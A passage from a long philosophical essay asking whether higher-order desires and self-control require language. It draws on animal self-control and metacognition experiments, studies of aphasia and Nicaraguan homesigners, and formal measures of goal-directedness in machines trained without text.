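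Charles Taylor's *What Is Human Agency?* (1977) comes closer to showing this. Taylor accepts much of Frankfurt's account but distinguishes two ways of assessing desires. In weak evaluation, a hungry person might put off lunch only because eating now would prevent her from swimming. In strong evaluation, she judges the desire itself to be noble or base, brave or cowardly. She might refuse to act on spite because she thinks it beneath her, even if acting on it would not interfere with anything else she wants.

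Taylor holds that strong evaluation depends on a vocabulary of contrasts. We understand courage partly by contrast with cowardice, and we learn such contrasts from people who already judge one another by them. It is hard to see how a chimpanzee without anything like this practice could regard its own greed as base. But an addict may want to be rid of his craving simply because the drug is destroying his liver. He has a second-order volition by Frankfurt's definition, though he hasn't judged the craving to be base. Taylor therefore makes a good case that one especially rich way of governing desires requires language, but he doesn't show that every way does.

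### Whether thinking about a desire takes a sentence

A second-order volition seems to involve thinking about a desire, at least in a broad sense of "thinking about". Anyone who wants a craving not to determine what they do must be able to identify that craving. A general wish for an unpleasant feeling to end is not enough, because a hungry dog could satisfy that wish by eating. The unwilling addict wants the craving to end *without* his acting on it, so his volition must be about the craving's effect on what he does.

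In his 2026 reply to critics, Bermúdez says that his argument covers only conscious acts in which a person takes a thought as an object, and he leaves open whether any other kind of thinking about thoughts exists. Frankfurt did not require such acts. He allowed that a person's will may conform to her higher-order volitions without thought or effort, as when someone who wants to be kind is kind by nature. The combined argument therefore has a gap, because a creature could have the volitions that Frankfurt requires without the conscious reflection that Bermúdez discusses.

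The requirement about parts also fits some cases better than others. A person checking whether one belief follows from another has to keep track of their structure, but a person who wants not to act on a craving for nicotine may only need to recognise the craving when it comes. *Bermúdez's view on inner speech* (Bernués and Jorba, 2025) similarly argues that people who report thoughts without words or images can refer to "this thought" and examine it without first putting it into a sentence. The paper also notes that Bermúdez's most detailed version of the argument, published in 2018, drops higher-order desires and keeps only evaluating one's own reasoning and attributing thoughts to others. His 2026 reply mentions higher-order desires again, but the examples he works through come from logic and attribution.

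The elimination of other forms is also open to doubt. Bernués and Jorba suggest that someone could check that Jan is taller than Mia by picturing Jan beside Júlia and Júlia beside Mia. A map also has parts that one can move and recombine, though it isn't a sentence. Bermúdez could reply that someone checking a picture is thinking about the people in it, not about her own thoughts.

Bernués and Jorba think experiments have shown that Bermúdez is wrong, at least about reasoning. In a 1981 study by Evans and Brooks, people judged whether conclusions followed from premises such as "if it is not a triangle, then it is not red" while repeating a counting sequence aloud, which makes inner speech difficult. They did no worse than people who kept quiet, and they answered faster. But the experimenters presented the inferences in words, and Bermúdez accepts written sentences as well as inner speech.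 Gardier and Geurten (2024) tested children between two and a half and four and a half, before inner speech is thought to develop. After each answer in a memory game, the children pointed to a picture of a confident or a doubtful character to show how sure they were. This is evidence that inner speech isn't necessary, but the children may have talked aloud, and they had already begun to learn a language. A better test would involve people who grew up without one.

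### Language as a training in self-control

Daniel Dennett gives language a different role in *Freedom Evolves* (2003). He grants that a bird that can fly wherever it likes has a kind of freedom, but thinks human freedom is to the bird's roughly what language is to birdsong. In his account, people developed their greater self-control by sharing reasons. Someone who expects others to ask why she did something needs to keep track of what she is doing and why. She can then ask herself the same question before she acts, and drop a plan she could not defend.

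This is mainly an account of how human self-control arose, and it could be correct even if some other process could produce a similar ability. Dennett also treats freedom as a matter of degree, so his view doesn't imply that every creature without language is a wanton.

In *The Voice of Self-Control* (2010), Alexa Tullett and Michael Inzlicht tested whether people still rely on words to restrain themselves. Participants had to press a button when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw another. Most trials called for a press, so pressing became automatic. At the same time, participants either repeated a word, which interfered with inner speech, or performed a spatial task with no verbal part. They pressed more impulsively while repeating the word than during the spatial task. The spatial task also divided their attention, so distraction alone doesn't explain the difference well.

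The experiment supports Dennett's idea that adults use words to control themselves, but they may have come to rely on words because they had them. Taking words away shows how adults normally hold back, but not whether a creature that never had words could learn to hold back in another way. Bernués and Jorba draw a similar conclusion from the wider research, that inner speech helps with inhibition, planning and switching between tasks but isn't necessary for them.

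The task also shows why we need to distinguish regulating an impulse from endorsing a desire. Regulating an impulse means stopping it, weakening it or keeping it from being triggered. Endorsing a desire means wanting it to be the one that moves you. A participant who holds back from pressing the button regulates an impulse, but she may have no view about whether she wants it to move her. The unwilling addict rejects his craving but fails to regulate it.

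### Waiting for sweets

In *Chimpanzees use self-distraction to cope with impulsivity* (2007), Theodore Evans and Michael Beran studied how chimpanzees control an impulse. A dispenser delivered a sweet every 30 seconds until the chimpanzee reached for the pile. According to Choi, in *Monkey See, Monkey Ignore*, the chimpanzees collected 17 sweets on average when they had toys such as magazines and toothbrushes, and 11 when they had none. They therefore waited about eight and a half minutes with toys and five and a half without.

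The toys may have distracted the chimpanzees without the chimpanzees intending it. Evans and Beran therefore added a condition in which the animals had toys and could see the sweets piling up out of reach. With nothing to resist, a chimpanzee that used the toys to resist temptation would have less need of them. Natural Rationality (2007) reports that most of the chimpanzees played significantly more when the sweets were within reach. A simpler explanation is that having to wait made them restless, and restless animals handle whatever is nearby. Dogs show something similar without toys. In *Reward type and behavioural patterns predict dogs' success*, dogs that lay down, kept their distance from the bowls or looked away from the food waited more often for a better reward.

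If the chimpanzees did play in order to hold out, they regulated the impulse to grab by controlling their own attention, which is more than being able to wait. But wanting 17 sweets rather than 11 is a desire about sweets. A chimpanzee could do all this without wanting its desire for the larger pile to be the one it acts on, so a clever wanton could do the same.

### Pointing at the smaller pile

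In 1995, Boysen and Berntson tested two chimpanzees trained with numbers. One of them, Sheba, had to point at the smaller of two amounts of sweets to get the larger. Without numerals, chimpanzees kept pointing at the larger amount even after 400 trials. They made the same mistake when the experimenters threw the chosen sweets back into the container instead of giving them to another animal, so the presence of a rival was not the cause. In *Size matters*, five experienced chimpanzees chose between groups of large and small sweets. They generally pointed at the group with the greater total mass and so received the smaller.

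Sheba's success with numerals suggests that symbols can help an animal control its desires, but later research makes it doubtful that symbols are necessary. *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task* (Vlamings, Uher and Call, 2006) reviews earlier results from other primates given the same kind of choice.

| Animals | With the food in view | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Kept choosing the larger amount | Numerals in place of food |
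| Japanese macaques | Failed with four raisins against one | Getting nothing when they chose the larger amount |
| Cotton-top tamarins | Failed, even when the larger choice earned nothing | Colours that stood for amounts, if the larger choice also earned nothing |
| Squirrel monkeys | Failed, even when the larger choice earned nothing | Getting nothing and having to wait before the next trial |
| Orangutans | Two succeeded, after 7 and 14 sessions | No change to the task |

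The two orangutans did better than Boysen's chimpanzees had done with numerals. Vlamings and colleagues then gave the task to 18 apes: 4 chimpanzees, 5 orangutans, 4 bonobos and 5 gorillas. Each had 30 sessions of 16 trials. In half the trials the raisins were in open dishes. In the other half they were hidden under coloured lids, which the apes had learned to associate with different amounts. Some individuals of every species solved the task, and the species did not differ systematically. The apes did better when the lids hid the food, and when they chose between one raisin and four rather than none and four.

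The coloured lids worked as simple symbols, so this result partly agrees with Boysen's. But hiding the food also makes it less tempting, so the improvement alone doesn't show whether the colour or the hiding was responsible. The orangutans that succeeded with grapes in full view are better evidence that an ape can overcome the impulse without a symbol to replace the food. Even then, success means learning to point at the amount it doesn't want, which an ape can do by finding out what each choice produces. The task therefore measures how well an ape regulates an impulse, but doesn't test for endorsement.

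### Knowing that one remembers

An animal that could monitor its own mental states would be a step closer to having attitudes toward those states. *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001) tested whether monkeys can monitor their memory. Two male monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from several pictures. On two-thirds of the trials, they could decline the test before seeing it and receive a less attractive food for certain. On the rest, they had to take it. A correct answer earned a better food and a wrong one nothing.

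The forced trials help show whether a monkey declines tests at random or because it has forgotten the picture. Suppose that a monkey remembers the picture on 60 trials out of 100 and guesses among four pictures on the other 40. If it has to take every test, it will get about 70 right, because about 10 of its guesses will be correct. If it declines tests at random, it will still get about 70 per cent of the remaining ones right. It can do better only by declining tests when it has forgotten the picture. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on the ones he forced on them, and they declined more often after long delays.

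Still, a monkey might have learned to decline after a long delay without monitoring its memory, just as it could learn to stop at a red light. Templer and Hampton therefore gave six monkeys new kinds of test in *Rhesus monkeys show robust evidence for memory awareness across multiple generalization tests* (2011), and the monkeys used the decline response in these too. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their mental processes. It also reports that when researchers impaired part of monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the animals sometimes behaved as though they did not know something they did know, which suggests that the monitoring is a separate process from the memory itself.

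Subias and colleagues distinguish procedural metacognition, which works through feelings such as uncertainty, from declarative metacognition, which involves explicit thoughts about one's knowledge. The psychologist Josef Perner worries that an animal may be uncertain, and act on the feeling, without knowing that it is uncertain. Bermúdez could use this distinction to accept all of Hampton's results, because he allows for simpler, wordless counterparts of thinking about thoughts. He would then have to explain why a wordless counterpart of a second-order volition could not give a creature at least some of the freedom Frankfurt describes.

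### Avoiding a temptation in advance

The results on memory don't show whether animals monitor their desires. A closer comparison would be an animal that avoids a temptation because it is likely to give in. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green's *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control* (1972) reports behavior that looks like this in pigeons. The pigeons nearly always chose two seconds of access to grain immediately over four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The experimenters then added an earlier choice between two keys. Pecking one led to the same temptation as before, and pecking the other led only to the larger, later reward. As the delay between this choice and the temptation grew, most of the pigeons came to prefer the key that removed the temptation.

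A person who did this might say that she didn't trust herself. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, whose work Dennett uses in *Freedom Evolves*, offers a simpler explanation that works for pigeons too. The value of a reward falls steeply at first as it moves into the future, then more slowly:

value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures how impatient the animal is. If k is 1 and we measure delay in seconds, the pigeon's preferences reverse without any change in its character.

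| Reward | Value at the moment of temptation | Value ten seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Two seconds of grain at once | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 2 ÷ 11 = 0.18 |
| Four seconds of grain after a four-second wait | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 | 4 ÷ 15 = 0.27 |

When the pigeon chooses ten seconds ahead, it pecks the key that leads to the more valuable reward, as it always does. This protects its present preference from a later one, but the calculation involves only grain and time. To have a second-order volition, the pigeon would also have to want its later preference not to determine what it does.

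### One controller over another

The same difficulty arises for a machine. Suppose engineers train the maze agent to reach a yellow target, and some of its mazes contain floor tiles that damage it. They then train a second network, which can block any move the first proposes and earns reward when the agent finishes undamaged. The second network learns to stop the agent from crossing the tiles, so one learned controller overrides another without either using words.

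Overriding another network is not enough for a second-order volition. A boiler has a cut-out that overrides the thermostat when the water gets too hot, but nobody thinks the boiler therefore has desires about its own desires. The new network may be similar. If it blocks every move onto a damaging tile, regardless of which desire led to the move, it is responding to the tiles and not to the first network's desires.

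Engineers could also let the second network read the first network's internal activity. The second network might then learn that a strong pull toward yellow usually comes before a reckless move, and block moves when the pull is strong. On Dretske's approach, one of its states would have the function of indicating the agent's own desire. That state would represent a desire without a sentence, but Bermúdez requires such a representation to be conscious, and nothing suggests that this one would be.

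An experimenter could then test whether the agent wants the desire not to move it or only wants to avoid damage. She could add a switch that turns down the pull toward yellow and see whether the agent uses it before entering a dangerous maze. One switch would prove little, because the agent could learn to press it just as the pigeons learned to peck a key. She would need several unfamiliar ways to weaken the pull, such as a route that keeps the target out of sight, and they should have nothing in common except that effect. If the agent used them without further training, it would be hard to describe its behavior without saying that it wanted the pull not to move it. Its reason could still be to avoid damage, just as the addict's reason could be to save his liver.

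Watson's objection applies here too. When the second network wins, one part of the machine has beaten another, and it isn't obvious why that counts as the agent controlling itself. Michael Bratman offers a possible answer for people, which is that some higher-order attitudes count as the agent's own point of view because they work as lasting policies about which desires to act on and hold her plans together over time. A network that only guarded against damaged wheels would not qualify. The case would be stronger if the same controller settled conflicts among many of the agent's goals, kept to its decisions when circumstances changed and revised them when they turned out badly. An experimenter could look for all of this in a machine that had never processed a word. Even if the machine did all of it, one could still doubt whether it cared which desire won, and Frankfurt's second addict was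 a wanton because he did not care which of his desires won.

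## People who live without language

Some people grow up without a language, and others lose theirs as adults. Studying them provides a test that studying monkeys and pigeons can't, because people without language have the same kind of brain as the speakers whose abilities philosophers want to explain. Most people who grow up without a language are deaf. About nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents (Begby 2023, *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*), and those parents hardly ever know a sign language. Deaf children of signing parents learn language on the usual timetable, but a deaf child with no signers at home and no suitable school may reach adulthood knowing only the gestures that he and his family have worked out.

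### Memories of a time before words

In *Thought Before Language* (1892), William James described the childhood of Theophilus d'Estrella, a deaf man who taught drawing at a school for the deaf in California. D'Estrella recalled that before he learned a language, he had stolen as a boy and come to feel that stealing was wrong. James thought this counted against the view that abstract thought needs words. If the account is accurate, it also counts against Taylor's claim that judging a desire to be base requires a vocabulary of contrasts.

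D'Estrella described these feelings in a language he learned later, so he may have applied the word "conscience" to what was, at the time, only a fear of getting caught. His memories alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. A witness might have been able to, for instance by noticing whether the boy put money back when nobody could have known he had taken it.

James had already printed the recollections of another deaf teacher, Melville Ballard, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Ballard wrote that two or three years before he began to learn written language, he had asked himself how the world came into being. In section 342 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks whether Ballard can be sure that he has correctly translated his wordless thought into words. Wittgenstein says he doesn't know what such recollections allow us to conclude about Ballard's past,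 though he doesn't accuse him of misremembering. Ballard's memory is even harder to check than d'Estrella's, because a boy wondering where the world came from may behave just like a boy looking at the sky. Ballard had also communicated with his family by gesture, so he was not entirely without signs.

Susan Schaller's *A Man Without Words* (1991) partly avoids the problem of memory, because she met its subject before he had a language. Ildefonso, as she calls him, was a deaf Mexican immigrant in his twenties. According to Neuroanthropology's *Life without language* (2010), his hearing parents could not teach him to sign. When Schaller signed to him, he copied her movements instead of answering. She then taught an imaginary pupil in front of him, and eventually he grasped that the sign for a cat stood for cats. He immediately wanted signs for everything around him.

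By then Ildefonso had already lived and worked in a foreign country, which is hard to do without planning. But Schaller, his teacher, did not test whether he was planning or following other people's lead. After he learned to sign, he could tell her little about how he had thought before.

### Adults who lose their language

Experiments are easier with people who have aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported that a man who had lost nearly all his grammar could still reason about causes and pass false-belief tests. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning* describes a later patient, PH, who had trouble with constructions like "he thinks that the toy is in the box", which some psychologists think children need in order to understand belief. PH did almost perfectly on a standard false-belief test. He also passed a nonverbal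 test of second-order false belief, which requires working out what one person wrongly thinks another person believes.

*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) studied arithmetic because it has something like a grammar. "The man killed the lion" and "the lion killed the man" contain the same words but mean different things, just as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers but give different answers. If people used the grammar of their language to do arithmetic, someone who could no longer tell the two sentences apart should also confuse the two subtractions. The researchers tested three men with severe aphasia, one of whom had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills.

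| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken words to pictures (guessing would give about 16) | 60 of 66 | 61 of 66 | 60 of 66 |
| Matching spoken sentences such as "the man killed the lion" to pictures (guessing would give 50) | 49 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Subtractions with the larger number first or second | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Calculations with brackets | 45 of 64 | 52 of 64 | 43 of 64 |

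The calculations with brackets included problems such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2). Ignoring the brackets and working from left to right gives 24 instead of 6. The three men made this error only seven times in 192 problems, so most of their mistakes were slips in calculation. They could also apply a rule repeatedly. When S.O. was asked to write larger and larger numbers below 3, he wrote 2.99, then 2.995, then 2.997.

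They did not do these sums in number words either. S.O. could write the correct word for only 14 per cent of the quantities the researchers showed him, but he wrote the correct numeral every time. However, numerals are shared symbols that people have to learn, and all three men understood many ordinary words. The experiment is strong evidence that adults can calculate without the grammar of their language, but it doesn't show that they can calculate without any shared symbols.

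The philosopher Fred Adams argues in *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (2020) that such patients support Fodor's view that people think in an inner code. The patients show that a person can think without relying on the grammar of a public language. It takes another argument to show that their remaining thoughts are structured like sentences, since some might work more like maps or pictures.

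### What the language areas of the brain do

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) combines the work on aphasia with brain imaging studies. In these studies, researchers find the areas of each person's brain that respond more to language than to a similar task without meaning, then measure those areas during other tasks. The language areas are mostly on the left side. They respond whether the person is listening, reading, speaking or writing, and are sensitive to both word meanings and grammar. They barely respond during arithmetic, formal logic, demanding memory tasks, reading computer code and thinking about what other people believe. These tasks use other networks, one for difficult problems in general and another for reasoning about minds.

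Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is not necessary for any form of thought tested so far. They say it isn't sufficient either, because some people reason poorly after brain damage but keep their full command of language. They also argue that communication seems to have shaped languages. Common words tend to be short, for example, and grammars tend to keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. Chomsky has argued that ambiguity would be a defect in a tool for communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what listeners can work out, whereas our thoughts don't seem to be ambiguous.

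The argument about design is weaker than the evidence from patients, because a code that suits conversation might also be useful for thinking, and Fedorenko and colleagues accept that the two functions are compatible. Imaging is also limited, because it shows which areas are active during a task but not whether the person could do the task without them. Varley and colleagues give this as a reason to study brain damage. The evidence from patients and the evidence from scans support each other, since damage to the language areas can leave intact the same abilities that don't activate those areas in healthy people.

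Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, argues that language is not a tool for anything. He compares it to art and holds that it creates thoughts rather than expressing existing ones, mainly so that people can communicate with themselves. But if language created the thoughts needed for arithmetic or for understanding beliefs, severe aphasia should destroy them, unless they can survive without language once it has created them. Researchers also disagree about where language is in the brain. Fedorenko and colleagues have replied to a critique titled *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*. If that title is right, low activity in the language areas is weaker evidence that a person is thinking without language, because she could be using other areas for language. That would not explain how PH passed tests about beliefs with so little grammar.

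### Nicaraguan signers

All these patients spoke for decades before they lost their language, so their cases can't show whether a child needs language to develop the same abilities. Rare evidence on that question comes from Managua, Nicaragua, where deaf children from hearing families came together at an expanded school in the late 1970s. Nobody there had a sign language to teach them, and they began to create one from their own gestures. Younger children who arrived later learned it from them and enriched it, including its signs for thinking and knowing.

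Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared eight signers from the first group with ten from the second on a picture version of the false-belief test. According to Scientific American, the signer chose between two last pictures, one showing a boy looking for a toy where he had left it and the other showing him looking where another boy had moved it. The first group were older and had more experience of other people, but they used fewer signs for mental states and did worse. Over the next two years, the signers whose language developed also got better at understanding false beliefs. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning the language caused the improvement. It may have done so by giving the signers words for mental states, but richer conversation would also have given them more practice in thinking about other people.

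Other deaf adults in Nicaragua never joined the signing community. They are called homesigners because each has developed a system of gestures at home. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four of them, aged 26 to 35, along with six signers from the first group at the school and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

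The false-belief test needed very little communication. Each participant chose the best of three plates of biscuits. All of them picked the plate with four, found that those four were fake, and then chose the plate with two real ones. Next, a newcomer who had seen none of this arrived, and participants earned money if they correctly predicted his choice. A second test used a matchbox that contained a key. Participants also did a photograph test, in which an experimenter took an instant picture of a toy duck, put a truck in its place and asked what the picture would show.

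| Group | Photograph | Fake biscuits | Matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First group of signers | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers | 7 of 7 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners understood that a photograph can show something no longer there, but they predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real biscuits. They remembered the trick and expected him to know about it too. Yet they had just held a false belief themselves, discovered the mistake and changed their choice. This makes it harder to defend Davidson's premise that a believer needs the concept of belief, at least if having the concept means understanding other people's false beliefs. Davidson's defenders could answer that homesigners are not entirely without language, because their gestures have some grammatical structure.

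The results don't show that language alone made the difference. Half of the Spanish speakers failed the biscuit test although they had heard Spanish since birth, so schooling or familiarity with tests may matter as well. The groups are also tiny. Four of the twelve homesigners and Spanish speakers passed the biscuit test, all of them Spanish speakers. If being a homesigner had no effect, that would still happen about one time in seven. The experimenters were also hearing, and deaf people may have learned from experience that hearing people often know things they don't. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018), a larger study of deaf young people in Peru, reached a similar conclusion to the Nicaraguan study.

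Begby doubts that such tests reveal a real weakness in understanding other people. Deaf people who learned language late do things every day that require them to take account of what others think, and he argues that researchers should not give a laboratory test more weight than those observations. Gagne and Coppola themselves report that the homesigners have friends, deal easily with strangers and show no signs of social impairment. The evidence suggests that homesigners have trouble predicting what someone with a mistaken belief will do, but it is unclear how much this affects the rest of their lives.

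Trouble understanding false beliefs could affect how homesigners hold other people responsible. When a man takes a colleague's lunch by mistake, she can accept his excuse only if she understands that he thought the lunch was his. A homesigner who missed this might blame him for stealing. None of these studies tested this, and a person could also learn from experience that people who take the wrong lunch often give it back.

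### Learning with language and thinking without it

A person may need language to develop an ability but not to use it. Children often learn multiplication by reciting tables, yet S.A. could still multiply when he had trouble with number words. Varley and colleagues accept that number words, and perhaps grammar, may help children learn mathematics. They also cite people whose mathematics developed normally although their language did not, which suggests that this help is not always essential.

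Understanding false beliefs is the clearest example of an ability that seems to need language while it develops but not afterwards. PH kept it after losing most of his grammar, while the homesigners did not show it despite decades of watching other people. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children with delayed language also have difficulty. Their vocabulary and grammar predict how well they do even on tests that use almost no words, so the difficulty is probably not just in following the instructions.

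Planning and causal reasoning seem to depend on language much less. Some people with severe aphasia can still plan. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, people who grew up with little or no language can learn mathematics, compare relations between things and work out chains of causes. Some of their reasoning develops late. Fedorenko and colleagues also report that the brain areas for language and reasoning are already separate in young children, but those children are about four and have been talking for years. Nobody yet knows how these areas change between six months and three years, when children start to learn words.

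These cases don't settle what an artificial system would need. The patients with aphasia show that thinking can continue without most of language, but they had human brains and decades of experience, so they don't show that a machine trained without text can think. The homesigners' difficulties may come from the way people normally learn, since a child without language misses many conversations about what others want, know and get wrong. Engineers could give a machine some of that information without words, for example by rewarding it for predicting the movements of agents that can't see everything it sees. Watching people was apparently not enough for the homesigners, but a network trained on millions of such episodes might learn differently.

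## Goal-directed machines trained without text

Researchers can study machines trained without text more directly than they can study people or animals. They can put a game-playing network into thousands of situations they have designed, read the numbers inside it, and change those numbers to see what happens. But first they need a definition of goal-directedness that doesn't involve asking the system what it wants. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and their collaborators have proposed several, all related to Dennett's intentional stance.

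### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. A "device" explanation gives a rule that fixes the system's output for each input. An "agent" explanation gives a goal, and predicts whatever output would best serve it. The observer starts by treating the two kinds of explanation as equally likely, watches the system, and then calculates

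probability that it is an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

They tried this by moving a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it, which still allows about 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. An agent wanted one of the balloons and took the shortest path to it, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the odds strongly favoured the device explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by more than 900 to 1. They also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66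 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because that balloon was so hard to reach that a simple rule would probably have missed it.

A thermostat falls on the boundary between a device and a goal-directed system, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A network that plays the board game Go without looking ahead counts as goal-directed, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than the enormous list of numbers needed to describe it as a device. This definition therefore doesn't require planning or any inner representation of the goal. The result depends on which rules and goals the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues call it a subjective probability.

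### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This excludes objects that only happen to produce a result that looks intended. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any plug, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

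Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it means to go only 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way on the other occasions. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it heads left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time. The two chances swap, so the mouse should head left to end up on the right. If it starts heading left after it has had time to learn about the new ice, it is an agent by this definition. The test resembles Heyes and Dickinson's requirement that an intentional action depend on information about what the action produces.

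A thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different network in a world that worked differently. They generally don't count the trained network as an agent, because it no longer changes.

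This is an odd verdict on the maze agent, which finds its way through new mazes without further training. The agent might take another route at once if the experimenter blocked a corridor, but if she swapped the controls for left and right, it would probably walk into walls until she retrained it. A network with memory could adapt even to swapped controls if its training included mazes in which the controls varied from one to the next. It might learn to try a move, see where it ended up, and steer accordingly for the rest of the maze, with none of its weights changing. The word "generally" allows for such a network.

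### A score for the mouse

Both tests sort systems into agents and non-agents, though the first gives a probability. A measure of degree comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, and it records how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

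score = the maximum, over models m, of the average of [log<sub>2</sub> m(a | s) − log<sub>2</sub> (1 ÷ N)]

Here s is what the system observes, a is the action it takes, N is the number of actions open to it, and m(a | s) is the probability that the model gave to that action. If the system makes several decisions, we add up the terms for all of them. Each model assumes that the system achieves the goal to some particular extent and assumes nothing else, so its predictions are otherwise as random as possible. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, such a model makes m(a | s) proportional to

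e<sup>β × expected value of a</sup>

When β is 0, the model gives every action the same probability, and as β grows, it gives the best action more probability. Taking the maximum means choosing the β that best fits the system.

Suppose that cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and that the mouse goes to the correct side 90 per cent of the time. The best model gives a probability of 0.9 to the cheese side and 0.1 to the other. Its average log probability is

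0.9 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 = −0.47

Random guessing gives log<sub>2</sub> 0.5, which is −1. The difference is 0.53 bits, where a bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| How often the mouse picks the cheese side | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 bits |
| 80 per cent | 0.28 bits |
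| 90 per cent | 0.53 bits |
| 100 per cent | 1 bit |
| 10 per cent | 0.53 bits |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms for the 80 per cent case, so their figure is 0.19 rather than 0.28. The last row is correct because the measure tracks how far behaviour departs from chance, and a mouse that avoids cheese nine times in ten is not behaving by chance either. One could add a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

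The score has other sensible properties. It is zero for any outcome the system can't affect, and it stays the same if we double the value of the cheese. In a small simulated world with a cliff and gusts of wind, an agent's score fell as the researchers made its moves more random. Its score for reaching the goal area also fell when they enlarged that area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

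A careless choice of outcome can make the score meaningless. Any system without randomness gets the top score if its goal is taken to be doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. A system that pursues something nobody thought to measure may get a misleadingly low score. These problems come from what the observer measures, whether or not the system uses language. All three definitions apply to the maze agent as readily as to a person.

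### In the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their objections to the mathematics uses a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random serves the goal of getting cheese as well as anything else does. MacDermott's team can answer that every mouse in this grid scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviour comes out as equally goal-directed. This is one of their weaker points, because MacDermott and colleagues present their score as a measure of evidence, and a grid without cheese gives no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

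Goal-directedness is harder to measure when two mice chase the same cheese. If each mouse chooses based on what it expects the other to do, neither choice comes first, and a measure designed for a single agent no longer fits. Game theory offers ways to handle such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

The broadest objection is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. The same difficulty arose with the beliefs of Malcolm's dog. MacDermott and colleagues sharpen the objection by proving that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its goal-directedness score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one. A mouse that can relieve its hunger only by reaching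 the cheese will therefore look at least as intent on reaching the cheese as on being full. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system.

Orseau and colleagues could accept much of this, since they offered a "relative definition". But a relative measure need not be arbitrary. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, and people who agree on that will get the same number. Likewise, everyone who agrees on the mouse's options and the outcome of interest will calculate 0.53 bits for the mouse. People may still disagree about which outcome to measure, but an experimenter can narrow that down by offering the mouse white cheese on one side and yellow plastic on the other.

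A low score can also mean that a system is incompetent, not that it lacks the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) for distinguishing the two. Researchers first measure what a system can do, then compare its behaviour with the best it could achieve given those abilities.

This matters for List's problem with his chess computer. He wanted free will to be independent of the observer, but he also appealed to what is practical for us. The measures don't vary with how clever or patient the observer is, but they still depend on which description she chooses.

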